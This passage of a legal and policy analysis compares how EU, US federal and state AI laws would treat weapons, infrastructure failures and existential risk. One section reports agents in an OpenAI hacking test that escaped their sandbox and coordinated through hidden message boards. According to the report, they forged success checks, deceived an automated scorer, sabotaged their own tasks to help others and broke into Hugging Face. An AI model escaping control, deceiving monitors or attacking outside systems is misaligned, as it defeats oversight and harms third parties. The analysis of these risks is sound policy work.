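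Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, analysed the talks and found that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Requiring consensus normally encourages both sides to make concessions, but here the two strategies together make agreement harder.

### Treaty or AI statute?

Unlike a national AI law, a treaty can bind rival countries. This is a large advantage because few governments will give up a useful weapon while their enemies keep it. Treaty negotiators can also draw on a century of law about who and what an army may attack, while the regulators who enforce SB 53 or the EU AI Act have no particular expertise in this area and little access to military secrets.

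The CCW is nevertheless poorly suited to preventing the worst outcomes. It deals with conventional weapons in armed conflict, so it would not govern AI in nuclear command, and it would probably not cover a government that used autonomous weapons to suppress peaceful protests. Verification would also be difficult, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of governments agreed on their own ban the following year, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties have surely saved lives, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the mine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect many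 civilians. It would do much less to reduce existential risk, because the states outside it would probably include those with the largest nuclear arsenals and the most advanced military AI.

National defence law can cover part of what the treaty would miss. Congress need not wait for Russia to agree before forbidding AI to launch nuclear weapons. It would give up very little, since no American President should want a machine to start a nuclear war. Congress could also require people to check what warning systems report. Limits on conventional weapons are harder for one country to adopt alone, because the fear of falling behind an enemy is more reasonable there.

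General AI statutes still have a role, but a weapons category probably isn't the best way to use them. A frontier model in a weapon will often be the same model a company sells to everyone else. Legislators can require the company to test how reliably the model follows instructions and whether people can stop it, whoever the customer is. If the law instead excludes a danger from the assessment because the customer is an army, as SB 53 does for lawful federal activity, the company has no legal duty to examine how its model might fail when used by the customer most likely to put it in a weapon.

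## Critical infrastructure as a category of use and as a target

Unlike weapons, power grids and water systems fall well within civilian AI law. Some laws regulate AI that helps run infrastructure, while others treat infrastructure as a possible target of a dangerous model. Either a malfunction or an attack could cause a blackout, but the two kinds of law place duties on different companies.

### Point 2 of Annex III

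Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The reason, given in Recital 55, is that a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. Legislators considered mass harm when they drew up the list, so a company applying it doesn't have to predict how many people a failure would kill.

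The category is narrower than its name suggests. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, sets out three conditions that must all be met. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and its operator must be a "critical entity" designated under a separate EU directive. The same software would not be high-risk under point 2 if a small water company without that designation used it.

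The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows what would count as a safety component. Under the draft, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm, for example by detecting a danger, limiting the damage or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs people or makes a service cheaper doesn't count.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
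|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic it observes | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Flags odd grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
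| Warns a control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm |
| Looks for intruders on the grid's computer network | No | Its purpose is cybersecurity |

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, yet it excludes the forecasting tool from the category. It also excludes another tool that detects anomalies in grid data, because a human operator checks the results, but that tool is hard to distinguish from the one in the table.

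The outage warning is the most doubtful case. The Commission reasons correctly that a false warning creates no outage, but a missed warning can let one spread. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without the operators noticing, so they didn't realise how many lines they were losing. The blackout that followed reached about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software wasn't AI and didn't control any equipment, but the operators relied on its alarms.

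The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. The Digital Omnibus has amended the Act's definition of a safety component. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A system now has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, efficiency or convenience do not have a safety function.

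This gives a company some influence over its own classification, since it can sell a grid controller as a way to save money. But under the draft guidelines, as Legal 500 explains, a disclaimer in the terms of use won't help a provider whose marketing promotes a high-risk use.

### The duties and their delay

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The operator must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists these and the other high-risk obligations under Articles 8 to 27. These obligations suit infrastructure well because an engineer can test how a controller responds to a broken sensor without taking a position on superintelligence.

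But none of these duties applies to infrastructure until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the date from August 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Systems on the market or in use by the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so a private utility could run an exempt system for that long.

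### What Montana kept and what it removed

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers AI-controlled infrastructure, but its main purpose is to limit regulation. It protects people's right to own and use computing resources, and requires any government restriction on that right to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican state senator who wrote it, blamed "fear-mongering" for the direction other states were taking, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

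His original bill was nonetheless quite strict about infrastructure. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone who let an AI system control a critical facility to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator also had to test a fallback plan for running the facility without AI, and review it every year. Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill in April 2025.

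| Element | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to switch off the AI's control | Required | Not required |
| Plan for running without the AI | Required, with testing | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Implemented, tested and reviewed annually | Developed "after deploying the system" |
| Systems covered | Any AI system in control of a facility | Only "critical" AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |

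The remaining duty is light. The operator's policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, but the Act sets no deadline for writing it and no penalty for failing to. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The Act seems to misnumber one of the standards it cites, as "ISO/IEC 4200" instead of 42001, but this matters little because operators can use any other recognised framework.

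The Act does not define "consequential decision". In laws on algorithmic discrimination, the phrase usually refers to decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan, so a utility could argue that opening a circuit breaker doesn't count. The better reading is that it does, because otherwise a section about power stations and water plants would apply to almost nothing. The Act also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to give information or recommendations, provided an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that advised control-room staff on which lines to disconnect might therefore fall outside the Act, even if staff nearly always followed its advice.

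The Montana Legislature's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) includes substations, electrical control centres, water treatment plants, refineries, dams and prisons in its list of critical infrastructure. The list is broad because Montana borrowed it from a law against trespassing, but it doesn't include traffic lights, which the EU's category covers.

Removing the shutdown duty also changed the examples of a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI system and restore human control, while the final Act lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list is open, so a Montana city could still defend a rule requiring an off switch, but it would have to prove that the ability to shut a system down is a compelling government interest, which the original bill stated.

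Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar measures. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* and the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) combine a right to compute with risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a conservative network of state legislators, also lists such a policy as a compelling interest.

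California considered a stronger but narrower rule. SB 833 would have required human oversight of AI that state agencies use to operate or control access to critical infrastructure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The bill would not have applied to a private electricity company. The state Senate passed it 37–0, but CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) lists it as held in an Assembly committee.

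### Infrastructure as a target

Laws on frontier models treat infrastructure as a potential target of attacks involving AI. SB 1047 named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the EU's code of practice mentions attacks on critical systems. But SB 53 names no target and covers any unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model if the harm could pass the law's threshold.

Leaving out the target avoids arguments about what counts as infrastructure, but it makes the law depend on a measure of damage that fits infrastructure badly, because people value a grid or a payment network for the service it provides. If a model shut down card payments nationwide for a week, shops might lose billions of dollars in sales while every computer and building survived intact. SB 53 counts damage to property, so the attack would probably fall below its threshold unless enough people died or were seriously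 hurt. The state would have had a better argument under the July 2025 draft, which referred to "rights in money or property".

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires California's Office of Emergency Services to look more widely at possible AI threats to infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, Courthouse News reported. Like the 2022 federal Act on catastrophic risk, SB 896 requires government to study the danger.

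Such attacks are worth taking seriously because the break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations in summer 2026 showed that models can move from one organisation's computers into another's without a person directing each step.

They are weaker evidence about power grids. Hugging Face runs a website, whereas an attacker who wants to cut off electricity usually has to get from a utility's office network into the separate systems that operate its equipment, and then understand that equipment well enough to misuse it. Human hackers did this in Ukraine in December 2015, opening circuit breakers remotely and cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours, largely by going to the substations and working the breakers by hand. A model that can do the computing part of such an attack might still fail at the engineering, but it would let many more people attempt one.

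### A blackout caused by a small controller

Suppose a private utility with three million customers installs an AI controller in 2028 to decide how much power each line carries. The controller has 20 million parameters, and its developer trained it on 10 billion sensor readings. By the rule of thumb used for the DNA model, the training required:

6 × (20 × 10^6) × (10 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^18 operations

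That is about 80 million times less than California's threshold for a frontier model. One hot evening a faulty sensor reports that a heavily loaded line has spare capacity. The controller shifts more power onto the line, which disconnects. Neighbouring lines then overload, and the whole region loses power for 30 hours. Seventy people die, mostly from the heat or because medical equipment at home stops working. Businesses lose $2 billion, and the physical damage comes to $100 million.

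The table shows which rules would apply if this happened in the place each one covers.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Disputed | The controller may be an efficiency tool or a safety component |
| EU systemic-risk duties | No | It isn't a general-purpose model |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Probably | It controls critical facilities |
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | No | It isn't a frontier model |
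| California's SB 833, if enacted | No | The utility is private |
| Ordinary electricity regulation | Yes | Reliability rules bind the utility whatever software it uses |

The EU result would depend on what the controller was for. Its provider would point out that it automates the grid and saves money, which recital 7 treats as non-safety purposes. A regulator could answer that the controller also keeps lines within safe limits, much as an AI system for traffic lights keeps cars apart. The regulator would have a good case if the sales brochure listed overload prevention as a benefit, but a much weaker one if it listed only cost savings.

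The Commission's examples strengthen the provider's position more than they should. In one, the Commission classes a system that detects overweight loads on bridges as high-risk, noting that the system isn't needed to manage the bridge and resembles an emergency button. A separate AI system that cut off overloaded power lines would fit that description, but the controller that overloaded them might not, because the grid depends on it for everyday operation.

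In Montana, the utility would need a risk management policy. If it had switched on the controller only a week earlier, it might not have written one yet, and it would not have missed a deadline. Zolnikov's first draft would have been far more useful. It couldn't have prevented the sensor fault, but a tested plan for running the grid by hand might have shortened the blackout from 30 hours to a few.

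The 70 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold, but the act doesn't cover a model this small. Even if the utility had put a frontier model in charge and it had made the same mistake, the accident would match none of the causes in California's definition, because it would involve no weapon, no cyberattack or listed crime, and no escape from control. The EU's rules on systemic risk are better here, since Recital 110 mentions major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, and the model's provider would have to consider them.

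The same deaths could also result from a frontier model that, acting without supervision, breaks into the utility and opens its breakers. SB 53's definition covers that risk, so a large developer should assess it before release. Point 2 of Annex III does not cover the model, because nobody intended it to be a safety component of the grid. Nor would it cover the software that might have detected the intrusion, since tools used solely for cybersecurity are outside the category.

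### Likelier disasters and models nobody deployed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 largely because he favoured regulating AI by use and was concerned about smaller, specialised models. The blackout supports his case for regulating by use, because utilities already know what happens when a sensor fails or a line overloads, and they have decades of accidents to learn from. A rule on use also puts the duty on a company that understands the equipment, and a regulator can check compliance without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

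Existing rules achieve less of this than supporters of regulation by use promise. Europe's rules don't yet apply and may not cover the controller, while Montana's require only a document. Supporters can fairly say that these are drafting faults, which legislators could correct by covering any system whose failure could cut off an essential service, whatever its provider calls it.

The other objection, which better drafting wouldn't answer, is that a rule on use depends on somebody deciding to use a system for something. Hugging Face hadn't deployed the agents that broke into it, and a power company attacked by a general-purpose model wouldn't have deployed that model either. Legislators could add every industry in the country to Annex III and still place no duty on the model's developer, who sold it for writing software or answering questions. Only a rule that applies to the model itself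 can require anyone to test for the danger in advance.

This is a decisive objection to relying only on rules based on use, and it matters most for existential risk. A badly designed controller can black out a region, but it has no means of attacking the next one. A capable model that escaped control might attack many utilities at once and keep trying if the first attempt failed. The controller still matters, because thousands of utilities may install one like it long before any model attempts such an attack.

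Some safeguards also serve both approaches. A utility that can disconnect its AI and run the grid by hand will recover faster from either a bad controller or a hostile model, and its engineers can start before they know which they are facing. Reports of near misses would also help with both dangers, and Moran's incident-reporting bill could provide them if it covered utilities as well as developers. Staff lose the skill of manual control if they never practise, which is why the annual test in Montana's first draft mattered. Manual control also can't replace a large transformer that an attacker has destroyed, and a new one can take more than a year to arrive.

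## The same events under different definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required one within 72 hours. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban cite the break-in as a reason for their bill. Applying each text to this event and four invented ones shows which words account for the differences.

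### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a more restricted form, and an unnamed research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model, which was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

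The agents got out through an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI let them use to install tools. Trouble there had started during training on 12 May, when an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the store, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

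On 8 July agents built a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged in under a week. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. They soon worked out how to forge the code that proved success, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they put much of their joint effort into fooling it. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing a task so that they could gather information for the others.

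The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier tests there. On 10 July an agent found working passwords that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day agents uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data and then run commands. About 700 agents joined the attack. They got from their first foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories. Activity fell mainly because many agents' runs had ended and the search had produced little of use.

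Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, after a separate alert. It told the public a day later.

Early accounts described the agents as looking for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scorer worked was a stronger motive than finding the answers, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and did not examine how the company had responded to the warnings.

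### Catastrophe, reportable incident or neither

The breach involved two of the causes listed in SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control. It caused no casualties, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so it was not catastrophic harm under the act. But the act's definition covers foreseeable risk, and a developer whose agents have taken over another company's servers can hardly claim that a worse attack is unforeseeable.

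Whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on a different definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the incident met each element, and that the last was the hardest to meet. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition.

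On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The evidence about falsified transcripts came out more than two weeks later. It strengthens the case for deception, though the agents' written reasoning was about tricking an automated scorer rather than people. A lawyer for the state could answer that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring. It would still be hard to prove that the catastrophic risk increased, and the official's conclusion is defensible. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Even a report under SB 53 would not have informed the public directly, because the act exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the copy on CounselStack.

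The FRONTIER Act would require a report despite the lack of harm. Under the U.S. House text, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has enough information to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly, and would have added little. If it reached that point on 5 July, when responders found the store compromised, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could reply that its leaders did not yet understand on 5 July what the agents were doing.

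The bill's failure to define loss of control could matter in other cases. After the breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Misconfigured test environments had left an internet connection open. A model that uses a connection its developer left open may not have "evaded" anything, even if the break-in looks the same to the victim.

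Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act requires the breach to be reported. Küsters thinks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably doesn't, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* but warns that future incidents may not be. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx cites a Commission official's view that the Act can apply once an escaped model affects the EU market.

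The exemption may cover only one of the two models. It looks weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial model and had an agent that ran code on Hugging Face's systems. It looks stronger for the research model, which did most of the hacking and was never for sale. A court could therefore require OpenAI to report GPT-5.6 Sol's minor part in the breach but not the research model's larger one. OpenAI did brief the Commission before publicly disclosing its agents' part in the breach, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It has also filed a formal report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used for messages (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

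Neither of the remaining two texts is triggered by the incident. Under the 2022 US Act, Homeland Security might briefly discuss the breach in its next report, due in 2033. The superintelligence ban depends on what a system can do. Nothing suggests that the research model could outperform people at most mental work or overthrow a government, but the bill's pause on models above 10^25 operations would probably have prevented its training.

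### Five events, five texts

In the first of the invented events, a frontier model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people. In the second, a specialised biological model gives the same help, with the same result. In the third, an agent copies itself to outside servers and does nothing more. In the last, people and institutions lose influence to AI over twenty years, without any single incident.

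| Event | 2022 US Act | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Something to study | Reporting disputed | Too little harm; report doubtful | Too little harm; report required | Pause would probably stop the model |
| Frontier model, 60 deaths | Too small | Systemic risk; report required | Catastrophic; report required | Catastrophic; report required | Model probably banned |
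| Biological model, 60 deaths | Too small | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Model possibly banned |
| Agent copies itself | Something to study | Systemic risk; report probably required | Too little harm; report unlikely | Too little harm; report required | Model probably banned |
| Twenty-year loss of influence | Not existential if people survive | Possibly a systemic risk; no incident to report | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only indirectly |

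The 60 deaths seem to fall under SB 53, provided the model's help was expert-level and not already public, but the act doesn't define "incident". If the attacker released the pathogen in three cities on different days and 20 people died in each, a developer could argue that there were three incidents, each below the threshold. If the attack killed 40 people and seriously injured nobody else, the developer wouldn't have to report it. The act's lower threshold of one death or injury applies to loss of control and to stolen or altered model weights, but not to help with a weapon.

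The specialised model falls outside three of the laws because it isn't general-purpose. The ban may cover it, because the ban's list of "precursor" abilities includes helping to design biological weapons. If the bill doesn't limit that list to general systems, it would prohibit a small protein-design model that nobody would call superintelligent and that the laws written with bioweapons in mind don't cover.

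If the copying agent takes its own weights, it has taken the model itself, and its developer can no longer switch off the copy. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on two grounds, the unauthorised removal of weights and loss of control. SB 53 also lists the removal of weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to CounselStack. If the agent copies only its instructions and keeps calling the model on the developer's servers, the developer can still cut it off.

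The EU's code of practice fits this event best. It names loss of control as a risk and asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's removal of its own weights, within five days. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that copying alone is not a "serious incident" under the Act. The ban would cover the agent on different grounds if, as Common Dreams reports, it prohibits programs able to "subvert shutdown commands".

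### Twenty years without an incident

The last event comes from the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they have needed people to run. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI can do nearly all of this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after the people they no longer need.

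Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it, since a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't. The effects could also reinforce each other. Firms that grow rich on AI could use the money to influence legislation, while voters rely on AI to understand it. People might find that they cannot recover the influence they have lost, even though no system has rebelled or escaped. That would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if everyone were alive and comfortable.

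The argument is a forecast based on incentives, with little direct evidence so far. It depends on AI replacing human work almost completely and on people failing to respond. They would have two decades to tax AI companies, reserve certain decisions for humans or break up concentrations of power, and AI advisers might help them see the problem. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that people's capacity to respond would also erode, and votes may count for less by the time most voters agree that they have lost influence.

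The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones. In accumulative risks, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. SB 53 could cover that final shock if it was, for example, an unsupervised cyberattack by a frontier model. But a developer would assess the attack like any other event with over 50 casualties and would have no reason to consider how fragile society had become.

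Gradual disempowerment need not have a final shock, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude it by requiring that harm arise from "a single incident". Deleting those words wouldn't be enough to include it, because nobody has died or lost property, none of the listed causes is present, and no developer's model has contributed much more than its rivals' have. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct", would have excluded it for the same reasons.

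The EU definition comes closer to covering this scenario because it includes foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole" and doesn't require an incident. The code also lists concentration of power among the examples providers must consider. Its loss-of-control entry doesn't help, because every model in this scenario may obey its owner perfectly. Each provider also assesses only its own model, so twenty companies could all truthfully report that their product alone would not disempower anyone.

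The ban's takeover test may never apply, because no single system in this story could disempower humanity. Its performance test might still prevent the process by prohibiting the general systems most likely to make people dispensable. But many specialised systems, each superhuman at one job, could have much the same effect and stay legal.

A legislature could include this slow risk by defining the danger as "a lasting loss of people's ability to direct or reverse the decisions of major institutions, whether from one event or many". This definition would be unworkable as a basis for fines or prison, because a company could not tell which sale broke the law and much ordinary automation would arguably count. It could work for government monitoring. The 2022 Act already requires a 30-year estimate and a ten-year forecast, which suit a slow risk better than a report due 72 hours after an incident.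 Officials could track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how many decisions on benefits and loans a person can overturn.

Air pollution law offers a partial model. It limits each factory's emissions before any one factory has poisoned a town, because regulators can measure total emissions and divide the reduction among factories. Human influence has no agreed unit, so a cap on each developer's share would be arbitrary for now. Rules on particular uses are more practical. A law could require that a person be able to reverse an AI system's decision in a court, a ministry or a bank, without anyone having to show that the decision threatens humanity.

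### Changing one element at a time

Very few of the differences come from the name. If California replaced "catastrophic risk" with "existential risk" throughout SB 53 and kept the definition, no result in the table would change. If it also adopted the 2022 Act's definition, which is human extinction, the 60 deaths would no longer qualify unless the same model could plausibly help kill everyone.

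The 50-person threshold gets more debate than its effect warrants. None of SB 53's five results would change if the threshold were a single death. Raising it to 100 could exclude the pathogen, depending on how many survivors were seriously injured. California and the FRONTIER Act differ on the breach and the copying agent because they have different rules on whether a loss of control must hurt someone before it is reportable.

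The list of causes matters most when an event has caused no countable harm. The copying agent qualifies under the EU code because the code lists loss of control in its own right. If Congress deleted loss of control from the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents, the developer would still have to report an agent that took its own weights. But it would have to report the Hugging Face breach only if the agents' deception met the same demanding test as in California.

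The type of system each law covers alone explains why 60 deaths count when a chatbot helps cause them but not when a biological model does; none of these elements does. Adding biological weapons to a list of causes a second time, or cutting the threshold to one death, would not change that.

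## The general arguments for and against explicit naming

People who want the law to name the worst outcomes have to show that the words would change how somebody behaves, because just relabeling SB 53's existing definition would not.

### A mandate that judges will accept

For forty years, US courts accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable, a rule called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended the rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, as Fortune (2024) reported, and judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. During oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, predicted that any future law on AI would have gaps, according to The Hill. Under the old rule, an agency's experts would have filled those gaps.

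Under another rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast "economic and political significance" must point to "clear congressional authorization". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that a general phrase in the Clean Air Act did not let the environmental agency push power companies away from coal. The law professor Adler (2024) observes that the Court has focused on whether Congress gave an agency the power it claims, rather than on how much power Congress may give away. According to PolicyRisk, the Court applied the doctrine again in 2026, to tariffs that President Trump had based on an emergency-powers law. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that the doctrine could also defeat federal rules on AI.

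These rules are the best practical reason to be explicit in a federal statute. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, expected more legal challenges to agencies with broadly defined authority. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* recommends clear definitions and an AI agency with explicit but fairly flexible powers. Politics is another reason to be explicit. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Senator Schmitt defended the Trump administration's suspension of various federal rules on the principle that every binding rule needs clear authority from Congress.

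President Biden's 2023 order was vulnerable on this point because it based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies. A company could have argued that Congress never meant that law to govern AI models. The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of the problem, because its Section 8 states who may halt a model and for what danger. But if the Secretary of Commerce read "imminent" broadly, a judge would no longer have to accept that reading. Congress could expressly authorise the Secretary to define the word, which *Loper Bright* permits within constitutional limits that the law firm McCarter & English describes.

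However, judges look for a clear grant of power, and Congress can make one without mentioning extinction. A law that let the Secretary suspend any model able to copy itself out of its developer's computers would be clear. Naming only extinction could narrow the mandate by leaving out smaller catastrophes. The doctrine is therefore a reason to name the power and the danger, with a threshold well below extinction. It applies only to federal agencies, so it gives California and the EU no reason to change their laws.

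### Dangers that a general duty would miss

Suppose a law requires a company to assess "serious risks to the public", and the company has a month before it releases a model. It can measure how often the model gives wrong medical advice by scoring a few thousand answers, but it has no agreed way to measure whether the model would resist a shutdown. Unless the law names shutdown resistance, the company will probably examine the medical advice thoroughly and shutdown resistance badly, if at all.

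China's testing standard for chatbots and South Korea's AI Basic Act both leave room for this, because neither clearly requires a test of human control.

In a 2024 CNAS report, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argued that companies, officials and journalists should distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential" risks, because confused debates make it hard to set priorities. But they considered catastrophic risks more likely and more urgent, and cautioned against fixating on worst cases. Their advice supports naming biological weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures more than it supports naming extinction.

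Naming some risks can also lead companies to neglect others. Once a law lists biological weapons, companies will build good tests for them and may treat everything else as optional. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms, at least in how researchers define their field. The EU's code of practice handles the problem sensibly by requiring signatories to assess four named risks and then search for others. A careless company can still report that its search found nothing, but it must assess the named risks, which include loss of control.

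This argument is stronger for causes than for outcomes, because a developer required to assess extinction risk would have to break it down into causes anyway.

### Acting before anyone can sue

Liability law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, and no official has to predict the accident. But damages cannot compensate the dead, although their families may sue, and after an extinction there would be no plaintiffs or courts.

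The incentive fails long before that point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Take a developer worth $100 billion that sees a 1% chance of its model causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the figures would be:

- harm if it happens: 10 million × $10 million = $100 trillion
- expected harm: 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion
- most the company can expect to pay: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

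The company would bear a thousandth of the risk it created. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. It also proposes compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages to address catastrophes that insurers can't cover. A court might add a large sum to the damages for a small accident that could have become a disaster. But the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and a disaster may happen without a small accident first.

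The best-known critics of precautionary rules are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will remain in control of it. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, rather than on restricting who can build powerful models.

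Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, says people should be more suspicious of a rule if it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

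The cases differ a great deal by these tests. SB 53 anticipates harm but restricts very little. President Biden bypassed Congress with his order but mostly used it to request information. The FRONTIER Act would let an official halt a model before anyone was hurt, sometimes without notice, although Congress would have approved that power in the ordinary way. The superintelligence ban would restrict the most, and it could imprison a researcher whose system had harmed nobody. A rule is extraordinary because of the duty it imposes, and any of the four could include the word "existential" without changing that duty.

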